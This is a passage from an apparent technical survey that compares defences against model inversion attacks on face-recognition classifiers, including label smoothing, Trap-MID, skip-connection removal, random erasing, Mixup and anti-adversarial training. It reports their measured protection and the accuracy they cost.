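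| −0.05 | 91.5 | 14.3 | 1.23 |

A label-smoothing factor of −0.01 lowered attack accuracy by 34 points and test accuracy by about one point. The loss in test accuracy cannot explain a drop this large. When an unsmoothed classifier was stopped early at 91.7% test accuracy, the attack still reached 89.7% accuracy, compared with 14.3% against the classifier trained with a factor of −0.05. On CelebA, a factor of −0.05 lowered test accuracy from 87.1% to 83.6% and attack accuracy from 81.8% to 26.4%.

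The protection varied with the network and the amount of data. Attack accuracy against a DenseNet-121 trained the same way was 40.7% on FaceScrub and 72.7% on CelebA, the latter only slightly below the 76.5% for the undefended network. On the ResNet-152, negative smoothing reduced attack accuracy from 90.1% to 12.9% with 40 FaceScrub photographs of each person, but only from 42.6% to 32.9% with ten.

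Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting tested which stage of PPA the defence disrupts by using different models for different stages. Attack accuracy was 83.3% when the undefended model both chose the starting points and guided the optimisation. It fell to 70.2% when the negatively smoothed model chose the starting points, and to 17.1% when that model guided the optimisation instead. Which model selected the final images made little difference. The defence therefore works mainly by disrupting the gradient.

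### Signs that the information was still there

The same team then tried to break its own defence. It made six changes to PPA, one at a time, and attacked a classifier trained on FaceScrub at −0.05. The accuracies are in per cent.

| Change to the attack | First guess | Top five | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 30.9 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 candidate starting points | 19.2 | 39.6 | 1.18 |
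| Step size ten times smaller | 2.7 | 9.4 | 1.38 |
| Step size ten times larger | 19.4 | 36.6 | 1.26 |
| Cross-entropy in place of the Poincaré loss | 23.6 | 55.9 | 1.01 |
| Added penalty for unrealistic images | 12.0 | 29.6 | 1.22 |
| Loss that raises the class score directly | 22.8 | 40.6 | 1.20 |

None of the changes restored the attack, but the full results are less reassuring than the first column alone. With cross-entropy, the evaluator placed the intended person among its top five for more than half of the reconstructions. Cross-entropy does worse than the Poincaré loss against undefended models, so the best loss depends on the model under attack.

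Changing one setting at a time also misses combinations. A larger step helps only if its direction is useful, so a new loss and a larger step size may achieve much more together than separately. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting did not combine them. Smith and colleagues later did, and recovered far more.

In earlier low-resolution tests, the defence weakened some attacks but not others. On a VGG16 trained on CelebA, a factor of −0.05 lowered test accuracy from 85.7% to 80.0% and reduced the success of several attacks, including KED-MI, which fell from 43.6% to 24.1%. But BREP-MI scored 48.7% against the defended model and 49.0% against the undefended one. This attack uses only the predicted names and guides its search by distance from the boundaries between people, so it never uses the confidence scores that the defence distorts. PLG-MI, which trains a generator with a separate input for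 each person, also scored about the same on both models (72% and 71%), but this is weaker evidence because its images from the defended model were poor and looked much alike.

Adversarial examples give the clearest sign of a hidden signal. An adversary changed each pixel of a test photograph by at most 8/255 of its range. Against the ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub at −0.05, the adversary forced any wrong name only 13.9% of the time, compared with 100% for the undefended model. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting read this as greater robustness. But when the adversary aimed for a particular, randomly chosen name, it succeeded 98.5% of the time.

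Any attack that makes the model give a chosen wrong name has also fooled it, so a small change must be able to fool the model at least 98% of the time. The first attack, the standard one, failed to expose this weakness because it tried to lower a confidence near 1, where cross-entropy is almost flat. The second attack worked because it raised the probability of a name that started near zero, where the slope is steep.

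Even the failed reconstructions leaked some information. The team trained a new ResNet-50 only on images from the attack, labelled with the intended names, and tested it on the real FaceScrub photographs. It named 16.5% of them correctly, compared with 61.2% when the training images came from attacking the undefended model. Guessing would score 0.2%.

### Trap-MID: giving the attacker something else to find

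Trap-MID plants shortcuts in the classifier that an attacker should find more easily than the face. Liu and Chen, in *Trap-MID* (2024), adapted the idea from a method of catching adversarial examples. Each person $c$ has a secret trigger $k_c$, a pattern as large as the image, and the developer blends it faintly into a photograph:

$$\Pi_c(x)=(1-a)\,x+a\,k_c$$

The training loss mixes ordinary classification with a second task, in which the classifier must answer $c$ for any photograph that carries the trigger for $c$, whoever it shows. With weight $\beta$ on the second task, the loss is

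$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(\Pi_c(x)),c)\big]$$

where $c$ is a random person. The photographs also go through random crops and similar changes, so that the triggers survive them.

A visible pattern would not fool an attack that searches only among realistic faces. Liu and Chen therefore train a discriminator to tell triggered photographs from clean ones and adjust the triggers to deceive it. Their theorem describes the balance they need. Let $\delta$ be a lower bound on how much better the classifier predicts $c$ from triggered images than from genuine photographs of $c$, measured in average log-probability. Let $\epsilon$ be an upper bound on how far the distribution of triggered images is from that of ordinary ones. Then

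$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_f(\Pi_Y(X)\mid Y)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_f(X\mid Y)\big]+\delta-\epsilon$$

Here $p_f(\cdot\mid Y)$ is the distribution of images that an attacker would infer for person $Y$ from the classifier. If $\delta$ exceeds $\epsilon$, triggered images are on average more probable under this distribution than genuine photographs. Liu and Chen note that this does not guarantee that an attack will produce triggered images.

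The definitions also limit how large $\delta$ can be. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so $\delta$ is at most the classifier's average cross-entropy loss on genuine photographs of the person. For a classifier that recognises people almost perfectly, this loss is close to zero, so the triggers must be almost undetectable for the theorem to help.

The trial used VGG16 classifiers trained on CelebA, with five training runs for each defence and five reconstructions of each person. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

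| Defence | Test accuracy | GMI | KED-MI | PLG-MI | LOMMA with KED-MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 86.2 | 14.3 | 56.5 | 95.8 | 79.5 |
| MID | 77.9 | 9.9 | 53.2 | 92.7 | 67.7 |
| BiDO | 79.0 | 4.9 | 34.8 | 89.2 | 63.6 |
| Negative label smoothing | 82.0 | 7.8 | 32.5 | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| Trap-MID | 81.4 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 61.3 |

Trap-MID lowered test accuracy by about five points and nearly defeated PLG-MI, which succeeded about 90% of the time against the other defences. Two further checks suggest that the trap worked as intended. Liu and Chen computed a signature of each person's trigger by averaging the hidden features of that person's triggered images. At a 5% false alarm rate, a detector based on these signatures flagged 78.7% of PLG-MI's reconstructions as triggered. Liu and Chen also sampled 30,000 images from the attacker's generator and checked whether the real face closest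 to each was public or private. It was private for 76.6% of the images when the target was undefended, 29.7% when Trap-MID defended it, and 26.5% when the generator had never used the target model.

LOMMA did much better. It trains extra models to copy the target's answers and attacks them together with the target. The copies learn from ordinary faces, so they learn to recognise people but not the triggers. An attacker can therefore weaken the trap without knowing it exists.

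Liu and Chen also designed an attack against their own defence. They gave the attacker the trigger signatures and changed PLG-MI to steer its images away from those signatures and towards the features of public faces that resemble the target. Attack accuracy rose from 6.2% to 70.4%, with a standard deviation of 35 points over the five runs. Four runs near 88% and one near zero would produce that mean and spread. If so, the trap usually gave no more protection than BiDO did against the unmodified attack. With public faces from Flickr instead of CelebA, attack accuracy rose from 0.9% to 31.0%.

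An attacker who has only the weights would not have these signatures, so the test gives the attack some advantage. It does show that the classifier had still learned the private faces.

### RoLSS: removing the last skip connections

RoLSS changes the network's architecture and keeps the usual loss. Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*, started from the connections that carry a layer's input past the layer. With a scaling factor $k$, a block of a ResNet turns its input $z_i$ into

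$$z_{i+1}=g_i(z_i)+k\,z_i$$

where $g_i$ stands for the block's own layers. In an ordinary ResNet, $k=1$. By the chain rule, the gradient passes back through the block as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{i+1}}\left(k+\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial z_i}\right)$$

The $k$ term lets the gradient bypass the block's layers. This makes deep networks easier to train, and Koh and colleagues suspected that it also helps attackers. RoLSS sets $k=0$ in the last of the network's four stages. A milder version sets $k$ to 0.2 for ResNets and 0.01 for DenseNets. The last stage of a ResNet has three blocks, so at 0.2 the part of the gradient that bypasses all three shrinks to $0.2^3$, or 0.8% of its former size. RoLSS belongs with the gradient defences because Koh and colleagues designed it to degrade the gradient that reaches the attacker, and it has no term that limits what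 the network learns.

They trained classifiers on FaceScrub and attacked them using PPA. The table gives test accuracy and then attack accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Undefended | Skips removed | Skips scaled down |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 94.7 / 90.8 | 91.4 / 71.9 | 94.2 / 79.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 95.4 / 86.5 | 93.0 / 65.0 | 93.8 / 70.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.7 / 78.1 | 86.9 / 24.5 | 91.7 / 56.3 |
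| DenseNet-169 | 94.3 / 77.2 | 72.1 / 6.8 | 93.0 / 61.0 |

Removing the connections lowered attack accuracy by about six points for each point of test accuracy lost on the ResNet-34, nine on the ResNet-152, seven on the DenseNet-121 and three on the DenseNet-169. Torp and colleagues achieved a reduction of five or six points by stopping training early, so these figures alone show little benefit. The scaled version looks far better on the ResNet-34, at 23 points, but it lost only half a point of test accuracy, or about 18 photographs, so a slightly different test set could change that ratio a great deal.

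Koh and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, between checkpoints of the original and altered networks that had similar test accuracy. Attack accuracy was then 10 to 15 points lower for the altered ResNets and 30 to 35 points lower for the altered DenseNets. The connections therefore affect vulnerability to the attack beyond their effect on test accuracy, especially in DenseNets. The evidence that the last stage matters most is less consistent. For a ResNet-34 without its last-stage connections, the paper gives an attack accuracy of 80.6% in one place and 71.9% in another. If the higher figure is correct, removing the second stage's connections protected the model more.

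The attack still reached high confidence on the altered networks, but more of the resulting faces failed to resemble the right person. For a ResNet-101, the model's confidence in the finished images was close to 1 with or without the connections, while attack accuracy was 24 points lower without them.

Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that the gradient simply has a harder path back through the network. RepVGG is a network that trains with skip connections and then merges them into plain layers that compute the same outputs. When Koh and colleagues attacked one such network, attack accuracy was 85.2% before the merge and 86.1% after. In two other versions, it also changed by less than a percentage point.

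Two networks that compute the same scores for every image have the same gradient with respect to the pixels, however their layers are connected. RoLSS must therefore work by changing what the network learns during training. An attacker cannot restore the old gradient by putting the removed connections back, but might still find a better way to use the new one. Koh and colleagues ran PPA and three low-resolution attacks with their published settings, and did not tune them to the altered networks in their main experiments.

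### LoFt: a narrow last layer

LoFt combines a limit on information with a limit on the gradient. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, describes it as a low-rank filter in the classification head, the last part of the network, which turns hidden features into class scores. If $h$ is the vector of hidden features, the head can be written as

$$o=B\tanh(Ah)$$

The matrix $A$ compresses the features into a much shorter vector, tanh squashes each entry to between −1 and 1, and $B$ turns the result into one score per person. CALoR, a similar defence that appears to be an earlier version of LoFt, pairs a compressed head with a new classification loss meant to make the attacker's objective misleading.

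Whatever loss the attacker chooses, the gradient that reaches $h$ is

$$\nabla_h L=A^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(1-\tanh^2(Ah)\big)\,B^\top\,\nabla_o L$$

If the short vector has $r$ entries, this gradient is always a combination of the $r$ rows of $A$, so it gives the attacker no guidance about any other direction in the hidden features. The middle factor also shrinks the gradient, because the slope of tanh falls from 1 at an input of 0 to about 0.42 at 1, 0.01 at 3 and 0.0002 at 5. If training drives the entries to large values, little of the gradient gets through.

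Neither effect necessarily removes the information that identifies a face. The classifier uses the same $r$ directions to tell people apart, so they must carry enough information to identify everyone it was trained to recognise. Shrinking the gradient is also a weak obstacle on its own, because PPA's Adam optimiser rescales small gradients. Saturation hinders the attack more when it affects only some entries, because it then changes the gradient's direction as well as its length.

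An attacker who has the weights can also work around the tanh. They can compute the scores with the unchanged classifier but replace the slope of tanh with 1 when computing the gradient. Or they can ignore the scores and search for a face whose compressed features $Ah$ match the intended person's row of $B$. A convincing trial of a narrow head would have to include such attacks.

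## Training trials: altering the training images

Developers can also change the training photographs instead of the network's layers. Random erasing blanks out part of each photograph, and Mixup blends the photographs of two people. Adversarial training adds changes too faint to see and trains the network to ignore them, while anti-adversarial training adds similar changes and trains the network to react to them. Adversarial training makes inversion easier, but the other three methods make the standard attacks much harder.

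### Random erasing

Developers first used random erasing to help networks recognise partly hidden objects. *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) turns it into a defence called MIDRE. Each time a photograph comes up in training, MIDRE picks a random share of its area, between 10% and a limit $a_h$, and covers a square of that size with the average colour of the ImageNet photographs. If the square would extend past the edge of the picture, MIDRE draws again. The square's size and position change every time, and the network never trains on a complete photograph. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, so $a_h$ is the only new setting. With a limit of 80%, the square can be 200 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, which leaves only a border.

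The table gives the original results on FaceScrub under PPA, with test accuracy first and attack accuracy second, both in per cent. MaxViT is a recent network that uses both attention and convolutions.

| Network | Undefended | Up to 40% erased | Up to 80% erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.2 / 88.7 | 97.3 / 48.2 | 93.3 / 13.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 95.4 / 86.5 | 97.9 / 42.4 | 95.5 / 16.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.5 / 95.1 | 98.2 / 47.0 | 95.8 / 15.7 |
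| MaxViT | 98.4 / 80.7 | 98.5 / 42.5 | 96.5 / 13.9 |

In these figures, random erasing barely reduces recognition accuracy and often improves it, but the undefended baselines look too low. In another FaceScrub experiment in the same paper, an undefended ResNet-18 reached 97.7%, not 94.2%. Erasing 40% of every photograph gave 96.1%, which is 1.9 points above the lower baseline but 1.6 points below the higher one. The ResNet-152 baseline matches the one Koh and colleagues published, so it may come from that earlier work.

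Zhang, Lan and colleagues trained their own ResNet-152 models on FaceScrub. With MIDRE, attack accuracy fell from 85.9% to 23.3%, but test accuracy also fell, from 96.4% to 90.6%. Torp and colleagues measured how much attack accuracy falls when early stopping lowers test accuracy. At that rate, the lost test accuracy would explain about half of the drop in attack accuracy with MIDRE.

### Why hiding part of a face helps

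Tran and colleagues separated two properties of random erasing by comparing it with two alternatives. One erased the same square of a given photograph throughout training. The other left photographs whole but dropped a random share of each person's photographs in every epoch. The table gives a ResNet-18's test accuracy, then the accuracy of the PPA attack against it, in per cent.

| Share hidden | Square in a new place each time | Square in a fixed place | Whole photographs dropped |
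|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 / 87.1 | 97.7 / 87.1 | 97.7 / 87.1 |
| 10% | 97.9 / 79.8 | 96.1 / 85.3 | 97.3 / 87.8 |
| 30% | 97.1 / 46.3 | 96.1 / 50.7 | 97.5 / 89.2 |
| 50% | 93.8 / 16.0 | 86.7 / 14.9 | 97.2 / 87.6 |

Dropping whole photographs gave no protection, even though the network saw half as many pixels, so the benefit comes from showing incomplete faces, and the total amount of private data matters little. Moving the square mostly helps accuracy. At 50%, the moving and fixed squares protected about equally well, but the network trained with moving squares was seven points more accurate.

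Tran and colleagues attribute this to the square's movement, which exposes the network to most of each photograph over time. But a square wider than half the picture covers the centre wherever it lands. At 50% the square is 158 pixels wide, so the central 17% of the picture stays hidden in every epoch, apart from small shifts due to random cropping. In a cropped face, this region probably contains the nose. Part of the protection may therefore come from the attacker's generator having to fill in, without guidance, a region the network was never trained on.

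The MIDRE paper explains the protection using features from the network's last hidden layer. It compares the features of whole private photographs, erased private photographs and PPA's reconstructions in an undefended network and in a ResNet-18 trained with 40% of each photograph erased. In the undefended network, the reconstructions fell in the same region as the private photographs. In the MIDRE network, they fell among the erased photographs and overlapped only partly with the whole ones. On this account, an attacker recovers what the network trained on, which here is an incomplete face. Each person's whole photographs still lay far from other people's, so the network could identify the people in them correctly.

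The evidence for this account is a set of two-dimensional plots of a few people's features, with each group outlined. Tran and colleagues report no measured distances. A mismatch would also appear if the attack had failed for some other reason, so the plots cannot show that the mismatch caused the failure.

False confidence is one such reason. Zhang, Lan and colleagues found that a MIDRE classifier gave strangers' faces an average top probability of 0.88, against 0.42 for an undefended one. Across eight versions of MIDRE with similar test accuracy, those more confident on strangers' faces tended to have lower attack accuracy (correlation −0.94).

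A low-resolution trial suggests that MIDRE does more than give attackers misleading gradients. The trial ran BREP-MI, an attack that uses only predicted names, against VGG16 classifiers trained on CelebA. MIDRE cut the attack's accuracy from 57.4% to 21.7%, while BiDO cut it to 37.4% at the same test accuracy of 79.9%. Because BREP-MI never uses confidence scores or gradients, false confidence probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

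Tran and colleagues also adapted the PPA attack to their defence. They gave the attacker the erasing range and blanked out a random square of each generated image at every step, to imitate the training photographs. Attack accuracy against the ResNet-152 fell from 16.0% to 10.5%, and the attack's loss fluctuated more from step to step. They tested only this one adaptation, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who change the loss or the step size.

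A test with human viewers was less clear. For each of the 530 FaceScrub identities, paid raters saw one reconstruction from a ResNet-101 trained with MIDRE and one from a TL-DMI model, and chose the better likeness. The TL-DMI images won 537 votes and the MIDRE images 509, a gap that chance could easily produce. Another 522 votes are listed as "neither" in the paper's text and "both" in its table, so it is unclear how often raters recognised the person.

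Erasing up to 40% of each training photograph (MIDRE) protected the ResNet-18 more than other common alterations did. Attack accuracy was 48.2% with MIDRE, 67.1% with CutMix, 74.2% with random cropping and 87.1% with blurring. CutMix pastes a patch of one photograph into another and splits the label between the two people.

### Input Mixup

Mixup also combines two photographs, but it blends them across the whole picture. For photographs $x_i$ and $x_j$ with one-hot labels $q_i$ and $q_j$, the network trains on

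$$\tilde x = w\,x_i+(1-w)\,x_j,\qquad \tilde q = w\,q_i+(1-w)\,q_j$$

The weight $w$ is drawn at random for each blend. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the loss on a blend is $w$ times the ordinary loss for the first person plus $1-w$ times that for the second. With $w=0.7$, this loss is lowest when the network gives the two people probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so their logits should differ by only $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$. Negative label smoothing keeps pushing the logits apart until training stops.

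A strength parameter $\alpha$ controls how thoroughly the photographs mix, because $w$ is drawn from $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the fainter photograph contributes 16% on average, and one photograph makes up at least 90% of the image in nearly half of the blends, so the network trains largely on normal faces. At $\alpha = 2.5$, the fainter photograph contributes 33% on average, and one photograph reaches 90% in only about 3% of the blends.

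Zhang, Lan and colleagues chose a strength of 2.5 for a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub and kept it for every other network and dataset. On that ResNet-152, attack accuracy fell from 85.93% to 10.93%, while test accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Early stopping would explain only about ten points of the drop in attack accuracy. These results do not extend to weak blending, so a developer who uses Mixup at 0.4 should not expect the same protection.

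Mixup gives the network soft labels as well as blended pictures, so the soft labels alone might be responsible for its effect. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained the same network with positive label smoothing, which softens the labels but leaves the photographs unblended. They also measured how each network arranges faces in its last hidden layer and how it responds to blended photographs.

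| Measurement | Undefended | Positive smoothing | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy (%) | 85.93 | 86.27 | 10.93 |
| Distance between photographs of the same person | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Distance between different people | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Probability given to the two people in a blend | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Error in the ratio between those two people | 2.23 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

The first distance is small when the network groups a person's photographs tightly. The last row gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's relative probabilities for the two people and the true proportions of the blend, so lower is better.

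Positive smoothing gave no protection, so Mixup's effect depends on blending the pictures, not on soft labels alone. Smoothing also pulled each person's photographs together and pushed different people apart, while Mixup did the opposite.

The ablation does not fully isolate the effect of blending, because Mixup and positive smoothing also soften labels differently. Positive smoothing spreads the softened part of the label evenly over everyone, while Mixup assigns it to the other person in the blended picture. Mixup probably also softens the label more, since at 2.5 it takes an average of a third of the label away from the main person, and smoothing factors are usually around 0.1. Training on blended pictures that keep a single label would show whether the mixed labels contribute anything.

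During PPA, the Mixup network produced smaller gradients than the undefended one, and the reconstructions were farther from the private photographs. Unlike MIDRE, Mixup did not make the network more confident when classifying strangers' faces. An attack that Smith and colleagues adapted to Mixup recovered much more than standard PPA did.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network resist adversarial examples by training on the worst small change available for each photograph:

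$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_k|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, and no colour value $\delta_k$ may move by more than $\epsilon$. For small changes the loss is nearly linear, and the adversary does best by moving every colour value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The inner maximum is then approximately

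$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,x,y)+\epsilon\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_k}\right|$$

Adversarial training therefore resembles ordinary training with a penalty on the total size of the gradient. In a picture with 150,528 colour values and a typical limit of 8/255 on the change to each value, an average slope of 0.001 per value would let the adversary raise the loss by about 4.7. An undefended classifier can have many small, scattered slopes that look like noise, but adversarial training removes most of them. The slopes worth keeping belong to features that differ between people by more than the adversary can change, such as the outline of the hair or the shape of the jaw. This plausibly explains why the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers look like faces, and it fits the higher alignment scores that Bordt and colleagues found after adversarial training on digits.

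Gradients like these also help an attacker. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object and animal. They trained one wide residual network normally and another adversarially, allowing changes of up to 10 of the 255 brightness levels. They then started from a plain grey picture and adjusted its pixels to raise a network's score for one class.

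The ordinary network classified the picture as a bird after 3 steps, but the adversarially trained one took 1,136. The ordinary network's picture consisted of repeated fractal patterns, while the adversarially trained network's showed a single recognisable bird. The ordinary network's bird score reached 150, against an average of 11 on real training photographs, even though its picture didn't look like a bird. The adversarially trained network's score reached 44, against an average of 7. Mejia and colleagues also measured the pixel-by-pixel distance from each reconstruction to the most similar training photograph. The average was 82.4 for the adversarially trained network and 97.1 for the ordinary one.

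The adversarially trained network leaked more than the ordinary one, even though it was less accurate on held-out photographs (78.5% against 84.9%). The experiment is weaker evidence about faces, because each class contains thousands of different birds and a recognisable image doesn't identify any one of them. It also included only one adversarially trained network. The gap in leakage may be smaller for PPA, which already works well against ordinary classifiers.

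### Robust and non-robust features

Research on adversarial examples explains these results by dividing what a network learns into two kinds of feature. A feature here is any number $f(x)$ that a network can compute from an image. Suppose there are two people, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The feature helps to tell them apart if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]>0$. It is robust if it still helps after an adversary has made the worst allowed change:

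$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{|\delta_k|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\right]>0$$

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is non-robust.

Non-robust features can be extremely reliable on ordinary photographs. For example, a faint pattern might shift each of the 150,528 colour values by 0.001 one way for the first person and the other way for the second. This is a quarter of one brightness level, too small for anyone to see. Each value might also vary randomly by about 0.05 between photographs. If a network multiplies each value by the sign of the pattern there and adds up the results, the sum averages about +150 for one person and −150 for the other. The sum varies randomly by only about 19, so the network is almost never wrong. But an adversary can reverse the answer by moving every value by 0.002 against the pattern. Real patterns are less reliable than this one because real pixels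 don't vary independently.

Torp and colleagues argue that non-robust features suit a private classifier because they identify people without showing anything a viewer would recognise. An attacker who tries to reconstruct a face from these features gets an invisible pattern, and a generator of realistic faces may be unable to produce even that. Their earlier regression found that robust accuracy predicted leakage across 18 classifiers, which suggested that MID, BiDO and TL-DMI work by shifting networks towards non-robust features. They then tried to cause that shift deliberately.

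### Anti-adversarial training

Their method, AT-AT, adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\min_{|\delta_k|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y')\right],\qquad y'\neq y$$

The label $y'$ is another person's name, chosen at random. The first term keeps the classifier accurate on normal photographs, and the second trains it to output $y'$ when the photograph has a tiny change towards that person. With $\lambda=0$, this is ordinary training.

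One training step goes as follows, with the settings for a ResNet-152 on FaceScrub.

1. Draw a photograph of one person and pick a different name at random.
2. Using the network's current weights, compute how each colour value affects the loss for the wrong name. Move every value by 0.00005 in the direction that lowers this loss. Do this three times, so that no value moves by more than 0.00015.
3. Compute the ordinary loss for the original photograph and the right name.
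4. Compute the loss for the altered photograph and the wrong name, multiply it by $\lambda=0.04$, and add it to the first loss.
5. Update the weights to lower the sum.

The total change is less than a twentieth of one brightness level, so the two photographs look identical, yet the network must give them different names, which it can do only by becoming extremely sensitive. Suppose the right name's logit is 5 above the wrong name's on the original photograph and has to be 5 below it on the altered one. By the same linear approximation as before, the absolute values of this gap's slopes must add up to at least $10/0.00015$, or about 67,000. For the gap of 5 to survive an adversary with a budget of 8/255, they must add up to less than 160. Both methods search for a small change at every step, but this one trains the network to be sensitive to such changes, while adversarial training trains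 it to resist them.

Using only non-robust features would make the classifier too inaccurate on a task as hard as face recognition, so Torp and colleagues keep the ordinary loss as the main term. Accuracy still sometimes drops suddenly in late epochs, so they save the weights whenever validation accuracy reaches a preset range, such as above 90%. The method needs fewer search steps than adversarial training. For a ResNet-18 on CelebA, 100 epochs took 2.14 hours, compared with 3.10 for adversarial training.

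Setting $\lambda$ to just 0.01 was enough to lower PPA's attack accuracy to 9.9%, with test accuracy at 93.6%. For values from 0.04 to 0.15, attack accuracy stayed between about 5% and 7%, while test accuracy fell to 89.9% at 0.15.

### A randomised test

To show that the extra term causes the protection, Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, randomly assigning five to ordinary training and five to AT-AT with $\lambda=0.04$. They then attacked all ten using PPA. Average attack accuracy was 84% for the ordinary networks and 6.5% for the AT-AT networks. Average feature distance was 0.79 for the ordinary networks and 1.22 for the AT-AT networks, so the AT-AT reconstructions also looked less like the right people.

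Torp and colleagues interpret this as a causal effect because they set the treatment themselves. The regression had compared defences that differ in many ways that could have affected both robustness and leakage. Random assignment removes that problem for differences that exist before training, and the results varied so little within each group that chance cannot explain the gap. Lost accuracy cannot explain it either, because their main AT-AT model scored 93.9% on test photographs and their undefended one 95.8%, and early stopping would turn that difference into a drop of only about 11 points.

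The test shows that adding this term makes PPA fail on this network and dataset, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed reason. Changing the loss alters the size and direction of the gradients, the shape of the class scores and the features the network relies on, all at once. PPA could fail because the network no longer encodes the face, or because the network is so steep and irregular that its gradients poorly guide an attack with standard settings. The results from the ten networks fit both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test the treated networks with attacks designed for them.

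The published settings for AT-AT on this network also include a lower initial learning rate and a different rule for choosing which weights to keep. It is unclear from the description of the test whether the untreated networks shared these settings. The test also did not include MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, so the evidence that those defences work through non-robust features is still only correlational.

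Mixup raises a further difficulty for a theory based only on non-robust features, because it resisted PPA better than AT-AT and gave up much less robustness when Zhang, Lan and colleagues trained both. AT-AT was also a weaker defence in their trial than in the original one. PPA reached 20.7% against their ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, compared with 5.8% in Torp and colleagues' results. Against a DenseNet-121 trained on CelebA, it reached 56.4%, close to the 65.1% for the undefended network. Torp and colleagues had tuned the strength, the size of the change and the learning rate separately for each network and dataset, and they had not tested DenseNet-121.

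## Comparisons across datasets and architectures: how much accuracy is lost

Most trials of a defence are run by the people who invented it, using their own networks, training recipes and baselines, so the accuracy losses they report are hard to compare. Zhang, Lan and colleagues trained eight defences themselves on the two usual face datasets, CelebA and FaceScrub, with two kinds of network, and attacked every model using PPA. Smith and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a partly different set of defences. Both groups found that defences usually reduce accuracy more on CelebA than on FaceScrub, but they measured very different leakage for several of the same defences.

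### Eight defences on two datasets

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for ResNet-152. Test and attack accuracy are in per cent. The ratio is how many percentage points a defence cut from attack accuracy for each point of test accuracy it lost.

| Defence | FaceScrub: test | Attack | Ratio | CelebA: test | Attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.4 | 85.9 | – | 91.8 | 73.3 | – |
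| Mixup | 94.6 | 10.9 | 43 | 87.7 | 19.0 | 13 |
| LoFt | 94.8 | 25.1 | 38 | 75.4 | 20.4 | 3 |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.2 | 16.0 | 17 | 86.9 | 37.3 | 7 |
| TL-DMI | 91.7 | 25.9 | 13 | 75.5 | 24.5 | 3 |
| MIDRE | 90.6 | 23.3 | 11 | 76.8 | 34.8 | 3 |
| BiDO+ | 93.2 | 52.4 | 11 | 85.8 | 36.2 | 6 |
| BiDO | 92.5 | 49.4 | 9 | 81.8 | 19.2 | 5 |
| Trap-MID | 93.1 | 70.4 | 5 | 87.3 | 53.9 | 4 |

Let $t_0$ and $A_0$ be the test and attack accuracy of the undefended model, and $t_d$ and $A_d$ those of the defended one. For Mixup on FaceScrub, the ratio is

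$$\frac{A_0-A_d}{t_0-t_d}=\frac{85.93-10.93}{96.39-94.64}=\frac{75.00}{1.75}\approx 43$$

The same calculation gives about 17 (69.93/4.18) for negative label smoothing and about 9 (36.53/3.85) for BiDO. On CelebA, it gives about 13 (54.25/4.11) for Mixup, about 7 (35.98/4.86) for negative label smoothing, and about 3 (48.74/16.27) for TL-DMI.

Mixup has the best ratio on both datasets. Its lead in attack accuracy alone is less certain, because attack accuracy on CelebA was 19.0% for Mixup and 19.2% for BiDO, and results varied by about two points over three runs. BiDO lost 10 points of test accuracy to reach that level, compared with 4 for Mixup.

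Zhang and colleagues repeated the FaceScrub test using PPDG, which extends PPA by retraining the generator on its own most promising reconstructions. PPDG recovered slightly more than PPA from almost every ResNet-152, but the eight defences ranked in the same order.

### Weaknesses of the ratio

The undefended models that Torp and colleagues stopped training early already had ratios of 5 or 6 on FaceScrub, so a ratio above zero does not show that a defence works. Trap-MID's ratio of 5 is no better than those of the undefended models, and BiDO's 9 is a modest improvement.

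The early-stopping baseline for CelebA is much less certain, because it comes from a model trained with positive label smoothing and an attack on only 50 people. When Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting stopped training that model early, its test accuracy fell by 8.3 points and attack accuracy fell by 16.3 points, a ratio of about 2. If undefended models behave the same way, TL-DMI, LoFt and MIDRE do little better on CelebA than early stopping.

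Small losses also make the ratio unstable. FaceScrub's usual test set has about 3,800 photographs, so Mixup's loss of 1.75 points amounts to about 66 of them. A loss half a point larger would give a ratio of 33, and a loss half a point smaller would give 60. The ratio is meaningless when a defence improves accuracy. Mixup raised the test accuracy of a DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub by 0.64 points and removed 72.9 points of attack accuracy, which gives a ratio of about −114. Ranking by ratio would put this result last, although it is the best in the comparison.

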